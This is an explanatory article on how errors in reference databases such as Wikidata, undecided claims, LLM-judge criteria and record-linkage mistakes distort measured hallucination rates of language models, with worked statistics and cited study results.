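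Automatic checks can't find most ordinary mistakes. If an editor enters 1931 as the birth year of a sculptor born in 1932, the date is plausible, so the error may remain for years. To find it, someone has to check the date against evidence outside the database.

### Published error rates

Several teams have had people check samples of facts from knowledge graphs, the term researchers use for databases like Wikidata. The standard papers give figures for related databases but not for Wikidata as a whole. The first three rows of the table come from Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, and the last comes from Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*.

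| Database | Facts checked | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| YAGO2, general knowledge | 1,386 | 1% |
| NELL, sports facts | 1,860 | 9% |
| Film and television facts from IMDb and Wikidata | 174 | 12%, within 5 points |
| DBpedia, general knowledge | 9,344 | 15% |

YAGO2 and DBpedia both take much of their content from Wikipedia, yet YAGO2 has an error rate of 1% and DBpedia 15%. The difference probably reflects how programs extracted the facts, which facts the researchers sampled and how strict the judges were. A tester therefore can't assume that either rate applies to Wikidata. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* audited 557 Wikidata questions and corrected five answers, which suggests an error rate of at least about 1% for that set.

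Letting language models check the records would be cheaper. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello tried this with four open models, and the resulting accuracy estimates were off by up to 45%. DeepSeek-V3 accepted only 52% of the true facts in the DBpedia sample and rejected 82% of the false ones, so it would have put the database's accuracy at about 47% when the real figure was 85%. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had no search tool, so current models may do much better. But a model would still approve a false date if it had learned that date from the same page a Wikidata editor copied.

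Marchesin and colleagues used the models more safely by having them vote on every fact, using the votes to sort the entries into groups of similar expected accuracy, and having people check a random sample from each group. Bad votes can make the audit less efficient, but they don't bias its result because people decide which facts are true. On real databases, this reduced the effort of checking by 11% to 54% compared with sampling without groups or grouping by the number of facts in an entry. For very large databases, the researchers trained small models to imitate the votes, so the large models had to judge only 0.25% of the facts.

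### Drawing and checking the sample

An audit of reference values could go as follows:

1. Save a dated copy of the database, and list the records that could serve as reference values.
2. Divide them into strata (groups) by property and by popularity, and draw records at random within each stratum.
3. Look up each fact in evidence that does not derive from Wikidata or Wikipedia.
4. Have two reviewers work separately, and let a third person with more time settle their disagreements.
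5. Calculate the error rate and an interval that expresses its uncertainty.

Stratifying by property is useful because dates of birth and employers have different kinds of errors, at different rates. The number of facts in an entry can be used as a rough measure of popularity. In the NELL and YAGO samples, Gao and colleagues found that entries with more facts tended to be more accurate.

Reviewers spend most of their time identifying whom or what a record describes. For example, they have to know which Michael Jordan a record describes before they can check where he was born. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend checking several facts about each entity. They draw entities with probability proportional to the number of facts in the entry, then check up to a fixed number of randomly chosen facts from each. The unweighted average of the sampled entities' accuracies is an unbiased estimate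 of the whole database's accuracy. On the film and television data, this method took 1.4 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for facts drawn one at a time. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) applies the same sampling designs to the step that links names in a text to database entries.

Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, assume an average of 45 seconds to identify an entity and 25 seconds to check a fact, which they take from that earlier work. At those rates, one reviewer would need 7.8 hours for 400 facts about 400 people, but only 4.5 hours for 402 facts about 134 people. Finding evidence about obscure people will surely take longer than 25 seconds, so these times are best read as minimums.

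Checking several facts per entry saves time, but each fact adds less information because facts in the same entry are often right or wrong together. If m is the number of facts per entity and ρ is the correlation between them, the sampling variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m−1)ρ, known as the design effect. With three facts per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.4, so the 402 facts give about as much information as 287 independent ones. Checking 287 independent facts would take 5.6 hours, which is still longer than checking the 402 grouped facts. An audit of dates of birth alone gains nothing from this method, since each person has only one.

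Independent evidence can be hard to find. Gao and colleagues told their annotators to look for several sources where possible, but two websites with the same date may both have copied it from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues also mention that an annotator could check many facts at once on a film's IMDb page. If the database was built from IMDb and Wikidata, this check would miss any error copied from IMDb, so the 12% in the table may be too low. A civil register, an official biography or a reference work that does its own research would be better evidence for a birth date. Reviewers should also look up the date before they see the recorded value, so that it doesn't influence them.

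The second reviewer matters because true errors are rare. Suppose 12 of 400 records are wrong and a single reviewer mistakenly rejects 1% of the 388 correct ones. The reviewer will report about 16 errors instead of 12, which raises the estimated rate from 3% to 4%. Two people working independently will rarely make the same false rejection, and the third person can resolve cases where only one of them does.

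Some records will remain undecided because the evidence is missing or contradictory. If the reviewers find 12 errors and can't decide on another 20 records, the error rate in the sample is between 3% (12/400) and 8% (32/400). Dropping the undecided records would give 3.2% (12/380), but those records probably contain a disproportionate share of obscure people and of errors.

### Twelve errors in 400 records

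Suppose the reviewers have settled every record in a simple random sample of 400 and found 12 errors, which gives an estimated error rate p of 3%. The usual textbook confidence interval, the Wald interval, is p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), where n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 1.3% to 4.7%.

The Wald interval is unreliable when errors are rare. If a sample contains no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the database's accuracy is known with certainty. Marchesin and Silvello simulated 1,000 audits of the YAGO sample, in which 99% of the facts are right. Each audit checked at least 30 facts and stopped as soon as the margin of error was no more than 5 percentage points. Only 20% of the Wald intervals contained the true accuracy, although 95% should have. This is partly due to the stopping rule, because a sample of 30 facts from such a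 database contains no errors about 74% of the time, and the audit then ends immediately with an estimate of 100%.

They recommend the Wilson interval, which contained the true value at least 95% of the time in the same test. Its centre is slightly closer to 50% than p is, and its width never falls to zero:

Centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

Half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)

For 12 errors in 400 records, the centre is 3.45% and the half-width is 1.72 points, so the interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%. If the sample has a design effect, n in these formulas should be the effective sample size, such as the 287 above.

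A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated audits, but most people want to know how likely it is that the true value lies in the interval they have. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) therefore uses Bayesian credible intervals, which start from a prior belief about the error rate and update it with the data. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, 12 errors in 400 give a Beta(13, 389) distribution, and its middle 95% also runs from 1.7% to 5.2%. The choice of method makes little difference here, but it matters more when an audit stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. The paper's method, which tries several priors at once, needed up to 47% less checking when the required precision was high.

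The size of the database hardly affects how many records the reviewers must check. In the 2024 experiments with Wilson intervals, an average of 116 facts was enough for the NELL sample of 1,860 facts, and 131 were enough for an artificial database of more than 100 million. The target margin in those audits was 5 points, which is too wide for grading language models. A margin of 1 point requires roughly 1,100 records when e is around 3%.

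Even the sample of 400 leaves a good deal of doubt about a strong model. If e could be as high as 5.2% and the model answers every question, reference errors alone could make a measured rate of 8% too low or too high by up to 5.2 points.

### From the database to the benchmark

An error rate for the whole database can be badly wrong for a particular test. Suppose that the 400 records came from two strata:

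| | Records | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented people | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Obscure people | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| All | 400 | 12 | 3% |

The 3% applies only to a test in which a quarter of the questions are about obscure people. For a different mix, the tester multiplies each stratum's error rate by its share of the test questions and adds the results. If half the questions are about obscure people, e is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5%. If 90% are, e is 8.2%. The 9% is uncertain, with a Wilson interval from 4.8% to 16.2%, so a tester who plans to ask mostly about obscure people should take more of the sample from that stratum.

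Such differences are likely in practice because an audit that draws facts at random will mostly check entities with long entries, which tend to be more accurate. Robertson and colleagues' test starts by picking entities at random, so someone with five recorded facts is as likely to be chosen as someone with five hundred.

Reweighting by popularity leaves some differences uncorrected, such as the rise in e that comes from dropping easy questions. It is safest to draw the audit sample from the final list of questions, which also makes the estimate more precise because the list is short. If reviewers check 400 of 2,000 questions, the interval is about a tenth narrower than the formulas above give, and if they check all 2,000, no sampling error remains.

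The audit result applies to one version of the test. When a database grows, Gao and colleagues update the audit by treating the new facts as a separate stratum, checking a sample of them and combining the result with the old one. In their experiments this saved up to 80% of the work of starting again. But they assume that existing facts never change, and Wikidata's editors often revise old values, so a tester who moves to a newer copy should also recheck every audited record whose value has changed.

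## Claims on which the database is silent

An audit of recorded values can't help with a claim for which the database has no value. If a model gives a birth date for a sculptor whose Wikidata entry has no birth date, the grading program has nothing to compare it with. The claim is undecided, meaning that the database neither supports nor contradicts it.

Testers can count undecided claims as false, drop them or report them separately. The study of nineteenth-century philosophers counted them as false. *Music Hallucination in Audio-Language Models* (2026) drops them, because a caption that leaves out a clip's tempo can't show that a claim about the tempo is wrong. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which checks AI-written papers against the originals, gives separate totals for supported, neutral and contradictory claims.

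Suppose that a share k of a model's claims contradicts the reference, that a share n is undecided, and that a share q of the undecided claims is false. If the other verdicts are all correct,

True rate = k + nq

Suppose the database shows a share k of a model's claims to be false and leaves a share n undecided, and a fraction q of the undecided claims are false. The true error rate is then k + qn. Counting undecided claims as false assumes q = 1. Dropping them gives a rate of k/(1−n), which is correct only if undecided claims are false exactly as often as decided ones. Reporting them separately requires no assumption about q, but shows only that the true rate lies between k and k + n.

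Some testers keep undecided claims in the total but never count them as errors, which sets q = 0. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does this for image captions when the picture doesn't settle a claim, and calls the resulting count a conservative estimate.

### Three rates from one set of verdicts

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) reports the shares needed to compare these treatments. Its benchmark, BeQu, prompts a model to list all the facts it can about an entity as short statements. The reference is a text corpus rather than a database, and contains the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. For each claim, a program retrieves the ten most relevant passages, and a language model classifies the claim as supported, contradicted or left open by them.

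The October 2026 version covers 20 models, though not the newest ones. The table shows six of them, averaged over five runs. The last three columns are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Supported | Undecided | Contradicted | Rate if undecided counts as false | Rate if undecided is dropped | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 28.2% | 4.7% | 32.9% | 6.5% | 4.7–32.9% |
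| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 26.3% | 2.8% | 29.1% | 3.8% | 2.8–29.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 61.2% | 36.8% | 2.0% | 38.8% | 3.2% | 2.0–38.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 14.9% | 2.5% | 17.3% | 2.9% | 2.5–17.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.7% | 70.3% | 8.0% | 78.3% | 26.9% | 8.0–78.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5% | 37.3% | 18.2% | 55.5% | 29.0% | 18.2–55.5% |

GPT-5.4's hallucination rate could be from 4.7% to 32.9%, depending on how many of its undecided claims are false. Across all 20 models, 43.8% of the claims were undecided and only 7.0% were contradicted, so the published rate depends more on how undecided claims are treated than on the contradictions.

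How undecided claims are counted also affects the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats GPT-5 Mini by almost ten points if undecided claims count as false, but loses by 0.8 points if only contradicted claims do. The 0.8-point gap is not much larger than the variation between runs. If the same share q of both models' undecided claims is false, Gemini is ahead whenever q exceeds 0.8/10.5, or about 8%. GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout also change places, by much wider margins.

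The bounds avoid these reversals, but they are too wide to rank the models. They separate only one of the 190 pairs among the 20 models. GPT-5 Nano's rate is at most 17.3%, just below Llama 4 Scout's minimum of 18.2%. Even that result depends on the verdicts being right, and the judge agreed with human raters in only 83% of the cases that Giordano and Razniewski checked.

### When knowing more looks like hallucinating more

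A model that gives more facts will usually go beyond what the reference covers. Giordano and Razniewski ran Claude Opus 4.6 with different amounts of reasoning. It gave 11 facts per entity at the low setting and 23 at the high setting. The supported share fell from 70.8% to 54.2%, while the undecided share rose from 23.7% to 40.8%. The contradicted share fell slightly, from 5.5% to 5.0%, so the lower supported share does not by itself show a loss of accuracy.

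More reasoning raised the model's hallucination rate from 29% to 46% if undecided claims count as false, raised it from 7.2% to 8.4% if they are dropped, and lowered it by half a percentage point if only contradictions count. A tester can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the extra claims are inventions or true details that the documents don't mention.

In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) studied programs that predict facts missing from a database, and looked up the missing answers in one such case. The query asked which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics, and the answer key listed only swimming and sailing. The program ranked each of these fifth, behind water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping. The score is the average of one divided by the rank, so the program got 20%. But those four sports were also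 at the Games, and adding the missing answers to the key raised the score to 82%.

Yang and colleagues also showed mathematically that if the key lacks many true answers, this kind of score rises more and more slowly as a program improves. The gap between two good programs can then be smaller than the random variation in their scores, so the weaker one may score higher. Their result applies to ranked lists, but a hallucination rate that counts undecided claims as false has a similar flaw, because a model that never made a false claim would still get a rate of n.

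### How much a larger reference would settle

BeQu measures how much information its corpus leaves out. For 100 entities, it collects up to 200 web documents instead of 20 and uses a language model to judge which facts in each new batch had not appeared before. On average, the first 20 documents contained 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of the information in 200. The search service allowed at most 200 documents, so the real coverage is probably below 41%.

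A tenfold larger corpus would not necessarily settle 59% of the undecided claims. Some of the extra information may be trivia that no model would mention, and some undecided claims are false in ways that no one would bother to deny in writing. Others are undecided because the passages conflict, so the judge has to leave the claim open, or because the program failed to retrieve the right passage, so the corpus appears to lack information it contains.

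Giordano and Razniewski argue that the rankings remain robust because every model is checked against the same corpus. That is plausible for recall, the share of the reference's facts that a model mentions, since all models are scored on the same facts. It is less convincing for the share of supported claims, because each model makes different claims. Gemini 3 Flash gave 45 facts per entity and GPT-5.4 only 20. The two had similar contradicted shares, 4.1% and 4.7%, but 56.7% of Flash's claims were undecided, twice GPT-5.4's share. A larger corpus could bring the two models' supported shares much closer together, or show that Flash made up many of its extra claims.

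*Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) proposes a useful test for any such measure, which is whether its estimate of a model's performance stays the same when true facts are removed from the reference. Suppose a random half of GPT-5.4's decided claims lost their evidence. Its rate of false claims would rise from 33% to 66% if undecided claims count as false, but would stay at 6.5% if they are dropped. The bounds would widen to 2.4–66% but still contain the true rate.

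Dropping passes the test because the imaginary gaps are random. Real ones aren't, and dropping can then give a precise but wrong answer.

### Absent entities are mostly real

People who count undecided claims as false may think that a model's claim is probably invented if Wikidata has no entry for its subject. Three databases generated entirely by OpenAI models provide evidence on this. Each was built by asking a model for facts about one entity, then about each new entity that appeared in the answers. Samples of the entities were checked against Wikidata and web search results.

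*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of these, GPTKB. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* describes the August 2026 version.

| Database | Source model | In Wikidata | Confirmed on the web | Confirmed among those not in Wikidata |
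|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o mini | 37% | 74% | At least 59% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 43% | 85.3% | At least 74% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 63.2% | 92.3% | 90.5% |

The "at least" figures follow from the other two columns. For GPTKB v1.5, only 43% of the subjects were in Wikidata. Even if web search confirmed all of those, another 42.3% of the subjects must have been real but missing from Wikidata, which is 74% of the 57% it lacked. For GPTKB 2.0, people checked the missing entities directly. They confirmed 90.5%, judged 4.9% plausible and found no support for 4.6%.

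A rule that treats every absent entity as an invention would therefore have been wrong about nine times out of ten for GPT-5.1. It would have been more accurate for GPT-4o mini, which made up series of fictional characters such as Agent 71 and Agent 72. The rule probably becomes less accurate as models improve. However, the three databases differ in size, and a larger one will include more obscure entities.

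An entity's absence from Wikidata still carries some information. In GPTKB 2.0, people found no support for 4.6% of entities missing from Wikidata, roughly double the already low rate of 2.0% in a general sample. Claims about a real entity can also be false. An automatic check of GPTKB v1.5 rated 19.5% of its statements false but only 11.3% of its subjects unverifiable.

The results of such checks depend on how the judge rates a statement when it finds no evidence. Three language models rated statements from GPTKB 2.0 as true, plausible, implausible or false. The shares they rated true were similar, between 76% and 84%. Llama 4 Scout, which used fixed search queries, rated 19.9% false and none plausible. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, rated 1.7% and 1.4% false, and 19.2% and 11.7% plausible. If a report gave only the share rated false, the same database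 would appear to have more than ten times as many false statements with Llama 4 Scout as the judge than with either of the other two.

### Judges that treat missing information as error

Many tests use a language model as the grader and allow only two verdicts, hallucinated or not. The grader then has to decide what to do with undecided claims, and its instructions may not say. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, a University of Helsinki study published in October, distinguish two criteria that a grader might apply:

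- Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support.
- Under factual correctness, an answer is hallucinated if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific detail that is false.

A wrong answer gets the same grade on faithfulness and correctness, as does a right answer with a false detail added. The grades differ when a right answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks. For example, if the reference answer to a question about the colour of a clear sky is "blue", the reply "blue, specifically cerulean" fails on faithfulness but passes on correctness.

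The researchers took 300 questions from three common test sets and collected answers from three small open models. A person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, searching the web where the reference wasn't enough, and found 401 hallucinated. A second person relabelled 300 of them and agreed on 90%. Seven language models then judged the same answers. In one prompt, the researchers told the models to mark anything the reference did not support. In another, they told the models to mark information missing from the reference only if it was false.

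The table adds up the published error counts for four of the judges. The human rate was 44.6%.

| Judge | Prompt | False alarms (of 499) | Missed hallucinations (of 401) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 381 | 4 | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 76 | 47 | 47.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Faithfulness | 255 | 15 | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Correctness | 58 | 66 | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 84 | 43 | 49.1% |
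| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 54 | 58 | 44.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness | 216 | 108 | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Correctness | 26 | 260 | 18.6% |

With the faithfulness prompt, all seven judges produced more false alarms than misses. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction most literally and flagged three quarters of the answers the person had passed. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as capable but seems to have applied the same instruction more leniently. Switching from GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 4.7 could lower the measured rate by 37 points with no change in the answers.

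The correctness prompt was also longer and laid out as a series of steps, so Valjakka and colleagues tested whether the layout explained the improvement. They wrote a short correctness prompt and a step-by-step faithfulness prompt, and gave all four versions to GPT-5 Mini. The model raised false alarms on 53% and 64% of the good answers with the faithfulness prompts, and on 12% and 11% with the correctness prompts, so the improvement came from the criterion. They also deleted the added details from answers before grading them for faithfulness, and the false alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

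However, judges missed more hallucinations with the correctness prompt. The faithfulness prompt forbids the judge to use outside knowledge, whereas the correctness prompt makes it rely on memory to assess whether an added detail is true. GPT-5.4's misses rose from 4 to 47. Llama-3-8B passed 260 of the 401 hallucinated answers, even though it had handled six simple practice cases correctly. The correctness prompt also lets through any error that the judge shares with the graded model in claims that the reference doesn't cover.

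The questions had short reference answers and small models wrote the responses, so the size of the effect may differ in other tests. It could well be larger when a model writes a long biography and the reference is a database entry with a dozen fields.

### What dropping leaves behind

Dropping undecided claims avoids false alarms of this kind, but it changes which claims the test covers. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, half about well-documented people and half about obscure ones.

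| | Claims | False | Decided by the database | False among the decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented people | 500 | 20 (4%) | 450 | 18 (4%) |
| Obscure people | 500 | 100 (20%) | 150 | 30 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 600 | 48 (8%) |

In each group, the claims that the database's records settle are false as often as those they don't. But dropping the unsettled claims cuts the share about obscure people from a half to a quarter, which lowers the measured rate of false claims from 12% to 8%. Weighting each group's rate by its original share of the claims, as in the audit of recorded values, brings the overall rate back to 12%.

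Reweighting doesn't help if decided and undecided claims differ within a group, as they usually do when a property can have many values. An incomplete list of a philosopher's influences can confirm a name but can't rule one out. Dropping undecided claims from the philosophers study would have made the rate for "influenced by" 0% instead of 89.6%, whatever the model said. The statements that BeQu's judge most often found contradicted were about types, places, dates and nationalities, which mostly have one or a few possible values. A test that drops undecided claims therefore mainly measures how well a model knows facts with few possible values.

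Models also make claims about things that don't exist. Giordano and Razniewski asked three models about 100 made-up entities, such as the Valdora Strait. GPT-5.4 produced 213 claims about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout produced 617 about 91. No accurate reference database has an entry for the Valdora Strait, so a program that drops undecided claims would discard nearly all of these hallucinations. A tester who drops undecided claims could add a separate set of invented names to catch such hallucinations.

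Before grading, BeQu selects only entities whose Wikipedia article has at least 2,000 characters, whose Wikidata entry has at least ten statements, and which a language model rates as informative, unambiguous and suitable for a test. The undecided shares might be higher for the entities these rules exclude.

But the amount of documentation doesn't affect every model in the same way, so a tester can't assume that the same correction will suit them all. In an earlier BeQu experiment with a different judge, the supported share of DeepSeek V3.2's claims rose from 37% for entities with fewer than 20 Wikidata statements to 48% for those with 50 or more, while GPT-5.4's fell from 69% to 62%. GPT-5.4 may make fewer claims about obscure entities and limit them to high-confidence facts.

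### Sampling the undecided claims

Testers can estimate q instead of guessing it by checking a random sample of the undecided claims against evidence outside the reference. Suppose they check 200 of GPT-5.4's undecided claims and find 30 false, which gives an estimated q of 15%. The estimated hallucination rate is then 4.7% + 28.2% × 0.15 = 8.9%. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 200 runs from 10.7% to 20.6%, which puts the hallucination rate between 7.7% and 10.5%. This range is about 3 points wide, compared with 28 points between the bounds without the sample, but it doesn't account for errors in the other verdicts or sampling error in their shares.

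This works only if the reviewers can settle most of the sampled claims. If another 30 of the 200 stay unresolved, the rate is between 8.9% and 13.2% before allowing for sampling error. The remaining gap is n times the share of the sample that stays unresolved, so a larger sample doesn't shrink it.

The quality of the search therefore matters more than the number of claims. In the check of the first GPTKB, a language model read five search snippets per statement and could rate 61% of the statements only as plausible. If the same share of GPT-5.4's undecided claims stayed unresolved, its bounds would still be 17 points apart. For GPTKB 2.0, a model that planned its own searches and saw a description of each entity left about 7% of statements in the two middle categories. *GPTKB 2.0* reports that the share the model called false rose from 0.5% to 7.7% without the descriptions, so reviewers need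 to know exactly which entity a claim is about.

The 7% applies to all statements, and undecided ones will be harder to settle. For some claims, such as the birth date of a private person who never published it, there may be no accessible evidence. In those cases the tester can honestly report only a lower and an upper bound, however much they spend.

Each model needs its own sample, because the undecided claims may be mostly true for a cautious model but mostly false for a careless one. Ranking models with similar rates also requires large samples. If q were 15% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, their rates would be 6.7% and 7.5%. With 200 claims checked for each, the sampling error would be about 1.3 points for Gemini and 1.8 for GPT-5 Mini, so their order would remain uncertain.

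### Where every claim must be traceable

In some uses, an unsupported claim is a failure even if it is true. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three language models write reports on data from two phones. An investigator must be able to point to the evidence for every statement in such a report. The researchers prompted the models to use only the supplied records, and reviewers checked each claim against those records.

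The six reports contained 595 factual claims, of which the reviewers found 424 supported, 163 unsupported, 4 contradicted and 4 overstated. Das and colleagues count both unsupported and contradicted claims as hallucinations, which gives a rate of 28.07%. Excluding the unsupported claims from the calculation would have lowered the rate to 0.9% and made the reports look almost ready for use.

The closed-world reading, which treats whatever is missing as false, is reasonable here because each claim is about what the records show. A claim the records don't support is wrong in that sense, even if the event it describes happened. The model also had the same records as the reviewers, so it can't have known a true fact that was missing from the reference. The same reasoning applies when a model summarises a document or answers from retrieved pages, and Valjakka and colleagues accept faithfulness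 as a proper target for such tasks.

One of the phones deliberately tested whether models would report findings without enough evidence. The rules for that case allowed no findings, because the 65 records supplied established nothing reportable. A file or a timestamp doesn't by itself show who used a phone or why. The models still made 48 factual claims about the phone. Reviewers judged 38 of them unsupported, but a grader that looked only for contradictions would have found one error.

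Applying the strict rule still takes judgement. The reviewers' first and second assessments differed on 118 of 612 passages, including some they later excluded as not factual, and they had to settle each difference afterwards.

A supported claim isn't necessarily traceable either. On the other phone, all three models reported all 27 facts the reviewers were looking for. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave valid references for 168 of the 189 claims that required one, and Qwen3-235B for 145 of 189. Llama-3.1-8B gave none for its 135, although the reviewers had found 85 of its claims supported. An investigator would have had to search the records again to use any of those claims.

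## Matching a claim to the wrong record

A grading program can mark a true claim wrong because it compared the claim with another person's record. If a model writes that the sculptor John Smith was born in 1931, the program has to pick the right John Smith from the many in the database. These mistakes mostly affect tests of free text, where no question identifies the subject in advance.

### From a name to a record

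GPTKB 2.0, the database that a language model generated, faces the same problem each time the model mentions an entity, because the entity may already have an entry. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* describes how its program decides:

1. It retrieves the five existing entries whose names are most similar to the new name.
2. A language model compares the statement containing the name with a short description of each candidate. If the statement lists "Munich" among an actor's notable works, for example, the entry for the Bavarian capital doesn't fit.
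3. The language model picks one of the candidates, "None of the above" or "Unsure".

The search can miss the right entry before any comparison takes place. More than 300 entries are called "Faculty of Law", one per university, so the right one may not be among the five results. The program therefore runs a second search among the entries with exactly the same name and ranks them by their descriptions.

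Older linking programs calculate a score for each candidate instead of using a language model, so the effect of a threshold is easier to see in them.

### Weighing agreements

The standard method dates from a 1969 paper by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. For each field, such as surname or birthplace, the program takes the probability of the comparison's result if the two records describe the same person and divides it by the probability if they describe different people. It then multiplies the ratios for all the fields together.

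R = P(observed result | same person) / P(observed result | different people)

Suppose a model mentions "John Smith, a sculptor from Leeds", and the database lists a sculptor named John Smith who was born in York. The probabilities below are invented.

| Field | Result | If the same person | If different people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Smith in both | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 |
| First name | John in both | 0.90 | 0.03 | 30 |
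| Occupation | Sculptor in both | 0.80 | 0.01 | 80 |
| Birthplace | Different | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The product is about 23,000, which is too small to settle the match in a database of 5 million people. If exactly one of them is the right John Smith, the odds in favour of any given entry start at 1 to 5 million, and the comparison raises them only to 23,000 to 5 million, or about 1 to 217. By the same figures, the database should contain roughly 15 other sculptors called John Smith who were not born in Leeds.

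If the surname is instead Zabrinsky, and one person in a million has it, the surname ratio rises from 95 to 950,000, and the same pattern of agreements gives odds of 46 to 1 in favour of the link. Winkler (2014), in *Quality and Analysis of Sets of National Files*, uses this pair of names to explain why programs should give more weight to agreement on a rare name.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently, but often they don't. Most people called John Smith come from English-speaking countries, so when both name and nationality agree, the product overstates the evidence for a match.

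Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one are linked, pairs below the lower one are not, and a person reviews those in between. They proved that this rule sends the fewest pairs to reviewers for given rates of false and missed links, as long as the probabilities are accurate. According to Winkler, almost all the pairs left for review in the 1990 US census were members of the same household whose first names and ages were missing. He attributes between half and three quarters of a program's success to preparation, such as splitting names into their parts and putting dates into one format.

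### Moving the threshold

Scheuren and Winkler (1993), in *Regression Analysis of Data Files that Are Computer Matched*, relinked two files of 10,000 records whose true matches they already knew. In their hardest case, the program could compare only names, an address and an age. They put spelling errors into a fifth of the last names and a third of the first names, and deliberately gave the program poor probabilities. The table shows totals of their published counts for four possible thresholds. The weight is the logarithm of R.

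| Lowest weight accepted | True links | False links | Share of links that are false | True links missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,265 | 177 | 2.7% | 34% |
| 2 | 8,546 | 238 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0 | 9,320 | 417 | 4.3% | 2% |
| −3 | 9,466 | 532 | 5.3% | Almost none |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to −3 recovers nearly all the missed links but more than doubles the false ones. Raising it from 2 to 4 loses 2,281 true links and removes only 61 false ones, so the share of false links stays the same. The false links that remain are presumably between different people whose records match in nearly every field, such as relatives with similar names at one address, and no threshold will separate them.

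Better information can reduce both errors. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) explains that fields many people share tend to produce false links, while fields that are often wrong tend to produce missed ones. Fields that change over time also cause problems. In *FlexRL*, Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026) compared several linking packages on simulated files with 200 people in common. At its default settings, one package found 122 of them on average and made 126 false links, while another found 80 and made 12 false links. FlexRL, which allows for changes in a field such as the postcode, found 114 and made 26 false links. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated data suit FlexRL's assumptions, so its advantage may be smaller elsewhere. Still, a grading program should treat a different employer as much weaker evidence against a link than a different birthplace.

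### The effect on the measured rate

Let m be the share of linked claims that the program compares with the wrong record, and let h be the error rate on correctly linked claims. The correctly linked claims add (1−m)h to the measured error rate. A true claim compared with the wrong record will pass only if it happens to agree with that record, which has probability a.

Measured rate ≈ (1−m)h + m(1−a)

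With h at 4% and m at 3%, the effect depends on the property:

| Property | a | From correct links | From false links | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Near 0 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 6.9% |
| Nationality | 0.3 | 3.9% | 2.1% | 6.0% |

False links, like reference errors, matter more for better models. If h were 1%, the measured rate for birth dates would be 4.0%, and about three quarters of the supposed hallucinations would come from false links.

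For simplicity, the formula treats every claim matched to a wrong record as true. Some will be false, and a false claim can also agree with the wrong record by chance, with probability b. If false claims are as common among these claims as elsewhere, the exact rate is higher than the formula gives by mh(a−b). In the nationality example, the difference is at most 0.04 percentage points.

The simplification is less safe when the model and the program confuse the same two people. Both are likely to pick a famous John Smith over an obscure one. Suppose the model gives the famous man's birth date in 40% of the wrongly linked cases, and its other claims in this group are true. The program then passes the false dates and marks the true ones false. If m is 3%, the program misses 1.2 percentage points of hallucinations and adds 1.8 points of false alarms.

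A wrong record is likely to agree with the right one more often than a randomly chosen person's record would, because the wrong record usually resembles the right one. For example, two people with the same Korean name probably have the same nationality. A test limited to nationality can therefore look nearly free of linkage error when many of the links are false.

The effect of a missed link depends on how the tester handles undecided claims. If the tester counts them as false, missing 10% of the links can add almost 10 percentage points to the measured error rate. If the tester drops them, the rate changes only if the missed claims are false more or less often than the rest.

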